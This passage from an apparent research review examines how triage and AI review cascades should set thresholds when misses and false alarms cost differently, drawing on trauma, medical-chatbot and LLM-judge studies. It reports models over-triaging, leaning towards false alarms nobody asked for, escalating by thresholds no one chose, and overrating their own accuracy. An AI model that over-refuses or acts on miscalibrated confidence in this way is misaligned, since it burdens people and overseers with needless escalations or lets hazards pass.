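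Frykberg took this as confirmation that over-triage can cause deaths in a disaster, but the data are limited. Four of the ten entries had 10 or fewer critically injured survivors. The 25% mortality at the Old Bailey in London was one death among four people, and the 33% at Cu Chi in Vietnam was one among three.

Isolation may also have raised both rates. Frykberg acknowledges that Beirut and Cu Chi had few medical resources nearby, so rescuers had to evacuate everyone, and the long journeys delayed treatment. In Beirut, six of the seven people who died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment, and those deaths are hard to blame on over-triage. Still, leaving out those two sites lowers the correlation only to about 0.90, so isolation can't be the whole explanation.

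More seriously, the over-triage rate and the critical mortality rate both depend on how many survivors count as critically injured. Suppose 100 patients go for immediate care and 5 die. If 20 count as critical, over-triage is 80% and critical mortality is 25%. If 50 count as critical, over-triage is 50% and critical mortality is 10%, although the same people received the same care. The share of survivors counted as critical ranged from 2.5% at the Old Bailey to 34% at Guildford. Differences in definitions, or in how badly hurt the survivors were, could produce a strong correlation between the two rates even if over-triage harmed nobody.

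Simulations give a more mixed picture. Frykberg describes one by Hirshberg and colleagues in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) simulated patients competing for trauma bays and operating rooms. Higher over-triage was associated with more deaths among the critically injured in some scenarios and fewer in others, depending on why over-triage had risen. For example, crews who send more people for immediate care may also find critical patients they would otherwise have missed. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per available treatment unit mattered more than the rate of over-triage.

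In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster* (2007), Nathaniel Hupert, who led that study, explained how capacity affects the value of over-triage. If a region can treat many people and the injured may die quickly, over-triage can help by getting more of them into care. With less capacity, over-triage becomes "much less valuable, and perhaps harmful".

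A 2025 guideline update, *Management of mass casualty incidents*, still warns that over-triage uses up resources other patients need and cites a reported link with mortality, but it calls the evidence unsatisfactory. Over-triage can probably kill by delaying urgent treatment, but the bombing data don't show how often it has.

### What routine over-triage costs in money

In ordinary times, the main cost of overtriage is financial. *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) covers 301,214 patients whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western US from 2006 to 2008. Of the 248,342 who met none of the national triage criteria, 34.3% still went to a major trauma centre. After adjustment for differences between patients, treating a minor injury cost $4,833 more at a Level I centre than at a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Sending all the low-risk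 patients elsewhere could have saved up to $136.7 million a year.

Much of this spending did little to prevent misses. The choice of hospital for low-risk patients depended largely on patient preference and distance, and the same regions under-triaged 37.9% of severely injured patients. But the paper's counts imply that at least 477 of the low-risk patients treated at major centres over the three years had severe injuries and did need a trauma centre. Redirecting all the low-risk patients would have sent at least 159 severely injured people a year to a less capable hospital first, and saved at most about $860,000 for each of them.

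The real saving might be smaller, because Newgard and colleagues could not tell how much of the price difference came from fixed costs, such as keeping specialists available around the clock. A trauma centre pays these costs whether or not it treats patients with minor injuries.

Other estimates vary widely. *Large cost savings realized from the 2006 Field Triage Guideline* (2012) put the US guideline's national benefit at $568 million a year, based on 12% fewer trauma-centre visits and a saving of $7,264 per case. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers*, a Canadian study, found that patients with minor injuries who were moved to a trauma centre cost 6.5% more over 30 days than similar patients who stayed in a local hospital, or about CAD$1.09 million a year in total. That comparison assumes the local hospital would have admitted all of them, so the extra cost was higher if it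 would have sent some home.

Researchers in England have tried to weigh such costs against patients' health. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, modelled a UK trauma system because the best balance between the two errors was unknown. The more recent *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* concludes that the choice of triage tool depends on how common major trauma is and how much weight each error gets. It adds that, judging by earlier economic evaluations, its "specific" tool, which accepts more misses to reduce false alarms, would probably be the most cost-effective. Even when a miss can be fatal, a health service may have better uses for its money than preventing the last few misses.

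### Spare capacity at the next tier

Tolerating many false alarms makes sense when the next tier has spare capacity, because an extra review takes little more than the reviewer's time. When that tier is full, an extra review displaces or delays another one, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent more harm than the review it displaces.

An operator can usually buy more capacity for an automated second tier. Li and colleagues paid $12 per 1,000 verdicts for GPT-6. At that price, judging the 495 false alarms in the earlier example would cost about $6, while human review at two minutes each and $30 an hour would cost $495. A language model can also judge each item separately, so its 500th verdict need not be worse than its first. Computing capacity can run short when traffic surges, and long answers can delay the requests behind them, but renting more hardware is generally quicker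 than hiring and training reviewers.

However, more hardware doesn't correct the mistakes the two models share. This is a reason to save people's time for the items where they are most likely to notice something both models miss.

AI can also help people review faster by drafting an assessment for them to check. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this frees up capacity only if checking the draft and correcting the errors that slip through take less time in total than doing the work unaided. In one of their examples, checking takes half an hour, and 15% of tasks later need corrections that average about 2.3 hours, so AI cuts the average time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours. But the long corrections hold up other work, so the average wait gets longer unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without AI.

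A second automated tier before human review can keep the human queue short. Suppose this tier receives the 595 escalated items, clears 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 5 of the 100 hazards. About 145 items go to human review, which one person can finish in under five hours. If that person misses 2% of the remaining 95 hazards, the system misses about 7 in all. Sending all 595 items straight to human reviewers would be safer only if they missed fewer than 7 of the 100 hazards while reading four times as many items.

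## Whether language models act on unequal error costs

A designer chooses the thresholds discussed so far, and ordinary software applies them. Many AI systems instead leave the choice to the language model. An AI agent that deletes a file without asking has in effect treated its own judgment as good enough. To decide well, the model needs a fair estimate of how often it is wrong and has to weigh that against the harm an error would do.

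### The thresholds models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the basic threshold rule, also tested whether eight language models follow it. They used records of human decisions, so each case had a known right answer. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

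Each case takes two turns. In the first, the model reads the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700), then makes a prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction and either acts on it or escalates the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

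The prompts in this part of the study gave no error costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But each threshold is right only for a particular loss ratio, and the last column of the table shows that ratio, calculated from the basic rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Loss ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
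| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini tended to act even when its prediction was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. At the other extreme, the lines fitted to the results for Llama 3.3 and Mixtral 8x7B imply that these models would escalate more than half of all cases even if their predictions were never wrong. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than its smaller counterpart. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions would therefore also lower the escalation threshold by 38 points, even with all settings unchanged.

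The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was higher than the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, although the models' true averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underrated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overrated itself by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. A content moderator with that profile would accept too many of its own verdicts, and checking only its average calibration would miss the problem.

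### Telling a model what an error costs

The obvious remedy is to state the cost in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so the models should have escalated whenever their chance of being right was below 75%. The table shows how often the models' choices matched that threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
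| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no cost stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and cost stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the error cost made almost no difference unless it also reasoned before choosing. Reasoning without the stated cost did not help either, because Qwen escalated less even though its predictions improved. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may be why stating the cost helped it even at the lowest reasoning setting. At its best, it still chose wrongly about one time in eight, at a loss ratio far below those that matter for safety.

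Other experiments asked models to decline questions they might get wrong, with mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer until the best policy was to decline most questions, but the models still answered nearly all of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls the leading models it tested "effectively penalty-blind". But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models declined more often as the penalty rose, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. The paper also describes an experiment in which a reward for declining influenced the models much more than a penalty for errors did.

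Training models to act on unequal error costs works better than prompting them to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the loss ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The trained model chose correctly almost every time at loss ratios from 2 to 50, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

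When the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually choosing one between 75% and 85%. This does no harm at a ratio of 50, where the threshold is 98% and the model escalates regardless, or at a ratio of 2, where it acts regardless. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. The training had taught the model to do the multiplication with a known accuracy figure, which a line of ordinary code can do, but not to find the figure.

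*Honesty over Accuracy* instead built the penalty for errors into the training reward. A right answer scored 1, declining scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. A model that maximises this reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% if λ is 9. Models trained with different values of λ learned different levels of caution. A single model that was told the value of λ each time performed worse than models trained for one value each, which is a drawback for a service that needs a different loss ratio for each subject.

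### Cost information that does not reach the decision

A model might fail to act on a stated cost because it didn't register the cost, or because it registered the cost but didn't use it. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations. Four models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, which are now old, classified 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes based on their medical details. The prompts stated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse, at ratios of up to 20 to 1.

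The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations. The probes could recover a woman's risk with an AUROC of up to 0.83, about as well as standard statistical methods can from the medical data. They could also recover which error the prompt had called worse. In the early layers, a probe may only be detecting the difference in wording, but the probes could still recover this information at the depth where the models were forming their answers.

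The models tested mostly failed to use this information correctly. A model should lean further towards "high" when the cost of a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and further towards "low" when the cost of a false alarm rises by the same amount. Liu and colleagues tried three phrasings on each of four models, and only the two larger models with the original phrasing shifted correctly in both cases, making 2 of the 12 combinations. When the prompt instead described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen-2.5-32B shifted towards "low" as that number rose. In most of the failing combinations, the model shifted in the same direction whichever cost rose, as if it were responding to the size of the number.

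When no costs were stated, all four models leaned towards false alarms, a balance that someone might want but no one had requested. They flagged between 88% and 98% of the women who had the condition or would develop it, and between 51% and 72% of the others.

The models answered without reasoning first, and the Qwen3.5-9B results suggest that reasoning might have helped. But the test was lenient because it checked only whether the answers moved in the right direction, not whether they moved far enough.

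### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

In medicine, the best-known evidence that a model gives too little weight to missed emergencies comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each with 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

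That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two conditions. According to the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about these conditions. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17%.

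The missed cases were emergencies because the patients might deteriorate. In several answers the chatbot recognised ketoacidosis and warned that it could get worse, but treated the patient's stable condition as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within two days. By the standard of the doctors who labelled the cases, it gave the risk too little weight.

The chatbot's triage errors were mostly on the side of caution. Among cases with a single right answer, over-triage was nearly three times as common as under-triage, and the chatbot recommended a doctor's visit in 65% of answers about patients who could have stayed at home. A separate safeguard, a banner offering a crisis line, appeared inconsistently, in 41 of 224 answers about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared every time the message gave only symptoms but never when the message also included test results.

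An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company made the same argument to Medical Economics and added that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompts told the chatbot to choose an option even if it would normally ask for more information.

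In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 cases, using one variant of each, and changed how the question was asked and how the model had to answer. The table shows under-triage on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

| Question | Answer | Under-triage |
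|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers to the rewritten questions gave almost exactly the original headline figure, but the advice was better than that figure suggests. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The two language models that had to assign each answer to one of the four options scored this one as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a small sample rated most of the answers safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

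The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health, so their retest doesn't rule out a fault in the product. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four versions of the emergency cases that they used, so it may have been no worse than the other models. With the original prompt, the six models still under-triaged the asthma patient who gave no test results in 8 of 12 answers, so the results don't show that scoring was the only problem. Newer models also miss some breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11.

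### Why psychiatric emergencies gave a different result

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used nearly the same four levels of urgency and found far fewer misses. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of a language model, 28 at each level, and presented each case to the chatbots in one long message containing all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. The figure was 8.1% when clinicians' ratings determined which cases were emergencies. Of the 786 errors at all levels, 763 were over-triage. Nearly half of the patients who needed to be seen within a day or two were told to seek help immediately.

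The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap with ChatGPT Health. Four of the 15 chatbots ran on models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested. In that retest, the six models together under-triaged asthma and ketoacidosis in 17% of answers, even in the most favourable format. These two conditions are dangerous because of how they can progress, which makes them a harder test than 28 emergencies with every warning sign spelled out. ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate also fell from 52% to zero when it was given textbook emergencies.

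How the psychiatric study described the task seems to matter less. The chatbots' instructions described the task as triage and defined the four levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed all of this and asked for a recommendation in one sentence, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies. The researchers suggest that companies may have trained their models to be especially cautious about mental health, which is plausible but untested.

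The product may also matter. According to the ChatGPT Health study's log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, the model with the lowest implicit threshold in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. This is at most a hint, because choosing a level of urgency is different from choosing whether to consult a person. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test.

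The psychiatric study also distinguishes ranking cases by urgency from drawing the lines between urgency levels, two skills that a single accuracy score combines. The chatbots agreed fairly well on the ranking but drew the lines in different places. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers derived a relabelling rule for each chatbot from its own pattern of errors, then applied the rules to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy rose, and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Much of the over-triage was therefore unnecessary for catching emergencies, and an operator could have removed it without changing the models.

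A system can also exceed its limit for one error while staying well within its limit for the other. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits for both under-triage and over-triage before testing, much as trauma surgeons do. The system under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases, above the 5% limit, but over-triaged only 11.0% of less urgent cases, below the 30% limit. A more cautious triage threshold might have brought both error rates within their limits.

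### Putting the costs into written rules

Another way to stop a model from choosing its own threshold is to have ordinary software make the decision. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, did this for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how soon a caller needs care. Their system gives a language model the nurse's notes and has it pick one of 314 published guidelines. Each guideline lists questions in order of urgency, from those that would send an ambulance to those that would keep the caller at home. The model answers every question yes or no, and the software takes the recommendation attached to the first yes.

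The guideline's assignment of findings to levels already reflects the harm that each kind of error would cause. In one test case, a 59-year-old woman's left arm went weak and recovered completely within five minutes. The correct recommendation is to go to the emergency department now, even though she feels well and a judge might be confident that the danger has passed.

The researchers tested the system on 566 invented cases and compared it with the same model, GPT-5.2, working without the guidelines.

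| Method | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model given the guideline to read | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model answers the questions, software decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

The gain was mostly a reduction in over-triage, and most of it came from giving the model the right guideline. Repeating the question would not have produced the same gain. In a test on 50 of the cases, scored on a coarser scale, the model working alone got 12 cases wrong in all ten runs.

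On those 50 cases, which the researchers have published, the full system was right 98% of the time and under-triaged one case (2%). Five nurses got 94.4% right. But even if the system's true under-triage rate were 5%, more than a quarter of samples this size would contain at most one under-triaged case. The cases also favour the system, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each of them to test one question in one guideline.

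The system did much worse on two sets of cases from elsewhere. It was right on 41% of the first set and under-triaged 34%, and it was right on 58% of the second and under-triaged 29%. Clinical experts judged that many of those cases left out details the guidelines needed. The system treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, so if nobody asked a caller about chest pain, it treats the caller as having none. Janiszewski and colleagues are working on a version that can ask for missing details.

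### From advice to evaluation

Error rates from the medical studies can't be used to estimate an AI judge's error rates, even though triage chatbots and judges both sort items when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The chatbots were advising patients, who can answer a question, come back when they feel worse or ignore the advice. A judge usually gives one verdict on a finished text, and if the cascade accepts that verdict, nobody looks at the text again. Telling a patient to go to the emergency department is also both a verdict and an escalation. A judge can call an item safe and still escalate it, and none of the medical studies tested that choice.

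DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this, and one of their tasks was content moderation, so their experiments are the most direct evidence that a first tier left to decide for itself when to escalate will follow a rule nobody chose. But they gave every error the same cost, so their results don't show whether a model would need more confidence to give a "safe" verdict than an "unsafe" one. Liu and colleagues varied the costs of the two kinds of error separately, though they tested old models on a medical question.

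Some of the medical findings are about how models make judgments, so they probably apply to judges too. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 of the missed emergencies. A cascade that escalated only answers with less than high confidence would have caught none of those emergencies. The chatbots' ranking of cases by urgency was much more informative. This is a reason to ask a judge how dangerous an item is, or which parts of a written policy it breaks, and to let software apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that in question answering, too, applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence gave better results than letting the models decide whether to answer.

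An operator who still prefers to state the costs in the judge's prompt can use Liu and colleagues' test. The operator runs the same items with a miss described as 2 times and then 20 times as bad as a false alarm, does the same with a false alarm described as worse than a miss, and repeats every run with different wording. If the verdicts don't move in opposite directions when the costs are reversed, the judge is not using the costs.

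## Setting and checking thresholds in different domains

Suppose a company runs four services through the same cascade, with a person as the second tier. The services recommend films, decide on loans, moderate messages about self-harm, and advise people who may be having a medical emergency. Each service needs its own thresholds.

### One cascade in four domains

| Domain | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
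| Film recommendation | A viewer starts a film they dislike, and can turn it off | A viewer doesn't hear about a film they would have enjoyed, but may come across it later |
| Lending | A borrower defaults. The lender loses money, and the borrower's credit record suffers for years | An applicant who would have repaid goes without the loan, or borrows elsewhere on worse terms |
| Messages about self-harm | Someone in danger gets no help and may die | The system removes a harmless message, such as one about recovery. The writer is hurt or embarrassed, but a moderator can restore the message |
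| Emergency medical advice | A patient with a dangerous illness stays at home, and may die or be left disabled | A patient makes a needless trip to the emergency department, and others there wait longer |

Lending shows why it matters who bears the harm from each error. The lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse too many people.

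The next table lists an assumed loss for each error, chosen for illustration. The unit of loss is one review by whoever would check such items, so a loss of 100 is as bad as having to do 100 of those reviews. The thresholds come from the formulas derived earlier, on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. Each cell gives the thresholds for a tenth of the assumed loss, the assumed loss itself and ten times that loss. "Any" means the verdict can stand at any level of confidence.

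| Domain | Loss from a miss | Confidence needed for "safe" | Loss from a false alarm | Confidence needed for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.5 | any / any / 80% | 0.1 | any / any / any |
| Lending | 100 | 90% / 99% / 99.9% | 20 | 50% / 95% / 99.5% |
| Self-harm | 5,000 | 99.8% / 99.98% / 99.998% | 10 | any / 90% / 99% |
| Medical advice | 10,000 | 99.9% / 99.99% / 99.999% | 50 | 80% / 98% / 99.8% |

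The film service should never pay for a review. Dropping a doubtful film costs less than reviewing it, even if both of the service's losses are ten times higher than assumed.

For self-harm and medical advice, a "safe" verdict needs at least 99.8% confidence even at the lowest losses considered. To show with 90% statistical confidence that a group of verdicts meets that standard, the operator would have to check 1,151 of them and find no errors. The first tier's confidence isn't enough to clear a message that could be serious, whether a missed suicide risk is as bad as 500 reviews or 50,000, so the operator doesn't need to settle which figure is right.

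The right way to treat "unsafe" verdicts about self-harm is less clear because it depends on what the system does next. If the system only displays a helpline number, a false alarm may do no more harm than the burden of a review, so the system should display the number without human review. If it removes the message or calls the police, a person should first check all but the most certain verdicts.

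The lending thresholds are the most sensitive to the assumptions. An applicant with a 3% chance of default should get the loan without review if a default costs as much as 10 reviews, but should go to a loan officer if it costs as much as 100. A lender can estimate the cost of a default from its accounts. Estimating how often it wrongly refuses people is harder, since it never sees whether they would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse.

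For medical advice, the reviewer's accuracy may matter more than the exact size of the loss. If a nurse errs on 1% of these cases, the "safe" threshold falls to about 99%. Changing the loss tenfold in either direction then moves the threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

These thresholds use the average loss for a domain, but some items within it are far more dangerous than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a medical system that assesses the risk of each case separately. Its reviewers are language models with assigned roles, such as nurse, pharmacist or cardiologist. One model lists the expertise a case needs, and another assigns each reviewer to one of three tiers based on the case's complexity and risk. The first tier has at most three reviewers, the second two and the third one.

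Each expert gives a risk rating (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The first tier's instructions are to escalate when unsure or when there are "red flags". A case moves to the next tier if any expert recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it, but the next tier can send it back. A final model reads all the opinions and decides.

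The system therefore escalates cases because of high risk as well as low confidence. It asked for human review more often when the last expert's confidence was high, and most cases with confidence above about 0.9 had been rated high or critical risk. A cascade with a confidence threshold would have accepted those verdicts.

However, the system has no numerical risk threshold that would show how much harm is acceptable to avoid a review. Instead, the models decide which cases to escalate. The higher tiers can also reverse an escalation. The second tier accepted 85% of the cases sent to it, and the third tier about 70%. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected cases were dangerous.

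In one ablation, a test that removes or changes part of a system, removing the first-tier experts reduced safety the most and removing the third-tier expert reduced it the least. This suggests that the first tier matters most, though the test removed three experts from the first tier and only one from the third. A second ablation changed the order of the models. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and the weakest in the last was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. Most cascades put the weakest models first to save money. If many hazards look easy, the first tier is where the system is most likely to miss them.

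The benchmark results are encouraging but don't measure misses in the sense used here. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system gave appropriate responses to 64.6% of a set of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On a triage benchmark it scored 62.0%, against 57.1%. The triage benchmark tests whether a model's choice matches a given ethical principle, such as fairness, when resources are short, and doesn't count emergencies that the model sent home. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system cost about six times as much per case as a single prompt and took 19 seconds instead of 4.

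In the clinician study, six doctors made their own decisions on 20 triage scenarios and then reviewed the system's. The system got 8 of the 20 right on its own and 12 after receiving the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. Feedback corrected four answers and spoiled none, but all four changes would be improvements one time in 16 even if feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one.

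The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61 for their average rating, where 1 is perfect. The score was −0.10 for whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks, so the doctors had no consistent view on that question. An operator who wants to train or test a risk rating on expert opinion would first have to get the experts to agree on what counts as a risk.

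### How the assumed costs change the best choice

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) state their error costs and vary them to see how the results change. They tested three language models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, a model chose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral and immediate referral. The researchers also scored simple rules, such as referring everyone immediately.

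The first of three sets of costs treats a missed emergency as catastrophic and gives referrals a low cost. The second is for when hospitals are nearly full, so needless referrals have a high cost. The third is a compromise between the two.

| Costs assumed | Lowest average cost | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies dominate | Always refer immediately (0.70) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91) |
| Hospitals nearly full | Llama 3.1 8B (1.31) | Always refer the same day (1.33) |
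| Balanced | Llama 3.3 70B (1.86) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.91) |

A different option performed best under each set of costs, and when emergencies dominated, a rule that uses no information about the patient did better than every model. Claude Sonnet also referred every emergency immediately, so its worse result came from the other patients. According to the published rates, it kept four patients at the centre who needed referral that day, and the first set of costs penalises such errors heavily.

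The mix of patients helped the simple rule too. Half of the 200 were emergencies by design, and only 40 could safely stay at the centre. The rule sent all 40 to hospital, while Claude Sonnet correctly kept 21 of them. In an ordinary clinic, where far more patients can stay, needless referrals could reverse the result.

The balanced result is also doubtful because the costs Gabriel and Olawuyi list for that scenario do not reproduce the averages they report. Those costs, applied to the published error rates, give about 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude Sonnet and 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, which would make Claude Sonnet the winner. Each of the three sets of costs would still have a different winner, so the main finding holds.

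Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average cost when hospitals were nearly full, even though it told 77 of the 100 emergency patients to go to hospital that day, when they needed to go immediately. Many people would reject that outcome however low the average cost, and would prefer to limit missed emergencies first and save money only within that limit.

### Capping the miss rate

An operator can put this preference into practice by capping the share of hazards the system may miss, for example at 10%, and then using the cheapest threshold that stays within the cap. The operator doesn't have to put a price on a death, although the cap still implies one. But the true miss rate is unknown, and a threshold may have done well on test data by chance.

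Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, allows for luck. It works with any model and has three steps:

1. The operator lists candidate thresholds, and for each one starts from the assumption that its true error rate is above the cap.
2. On labelled data that played no part in training, the operator calculates how likely such a good result would be if the assumption were true. This probability is the p-value.
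3. The operator keeps the thresholds with p-values low enough to reject the assumption, then picks whichever of them is cheapest.

Suppose the test data contain 100 hazards, the cap on the miss rate is 10%, and the operator accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad threshold. A threshold that misses 5 of the 100 hazards has a p-value of 0.058 and passes. One that misses 6 has a p-value of 0.117 and fails, even though its 6% miss rate is well below the cap.

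Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk by the number of thresholds, so with ten candidates, each needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, which allows at most 3 misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which is less wasteful. The operator starts with the most cautious threshold, tests less cautious ones in order, and stops at the first failure. If the operator fixed the order before looking at the data, no correction is needed and up to 5 misses remain acceptable.

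In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi applied fixed-sequence testing to a cascade of judges to cap the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human majority. They measured confidence by prompting a judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. This method reduced GPT-4-turbo's average calibration error from about 22 points to 9.5.

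On pairs of summaries, the cascade in *Trust or Escalate* reached its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs and abstained on the rest. Raising the target to 95% cut the share with verdicts to 28.9%.

The method relies on agreement rising with confidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often fails when a judge picks the best of many answers instead of the better of two, because the judge has to spread its confidence over all of them. The paper's solution first finds a shortlist long enough to contain the answer people prefer with, say, 90% probability. It then picks one answer from the shortlist, but only if that answer's lead over the others is large enough to pass a fixed-sequence test, again at 90%. If both stages work as intended, people agree with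 at least 81% of the accepted choices (0.9 × 0.9).

With ten summaries to choose from, Qwen2.5-72B met the 81% target in 95.8% of random splits using two stages, and in 72.6% using one. The second stage also increased the share of items that received a verdict from 50% to 64%. A cascade of three Qwen models raised that share to 78%, with the largest model giving only about a quarter of the verdicts. The combined guarantee further assumes that the shortlist is more reliable when the lead is larger, which Li, Zhou and colleagues checked only by experiment. Like the other methods, it requires new items to resemble the test data.

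### Why a cap on overall errors does not protect rare hazards

Both of these guarantees limit errors among all accepted verdicts rather than the share of hazards missed. If 100 of 10,000 items are hazardous, a cascade that accepts verdicts on 9,000 items with 95% agreement can be wrong about 450 of them, and those 450 could include all 100 hazards.

A limit on missed hazards has the same weakness when it is set as a share of all items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the example of a filter whose missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of everything it checks. If only 1% of items are relevant, the filter could be missing half of them.

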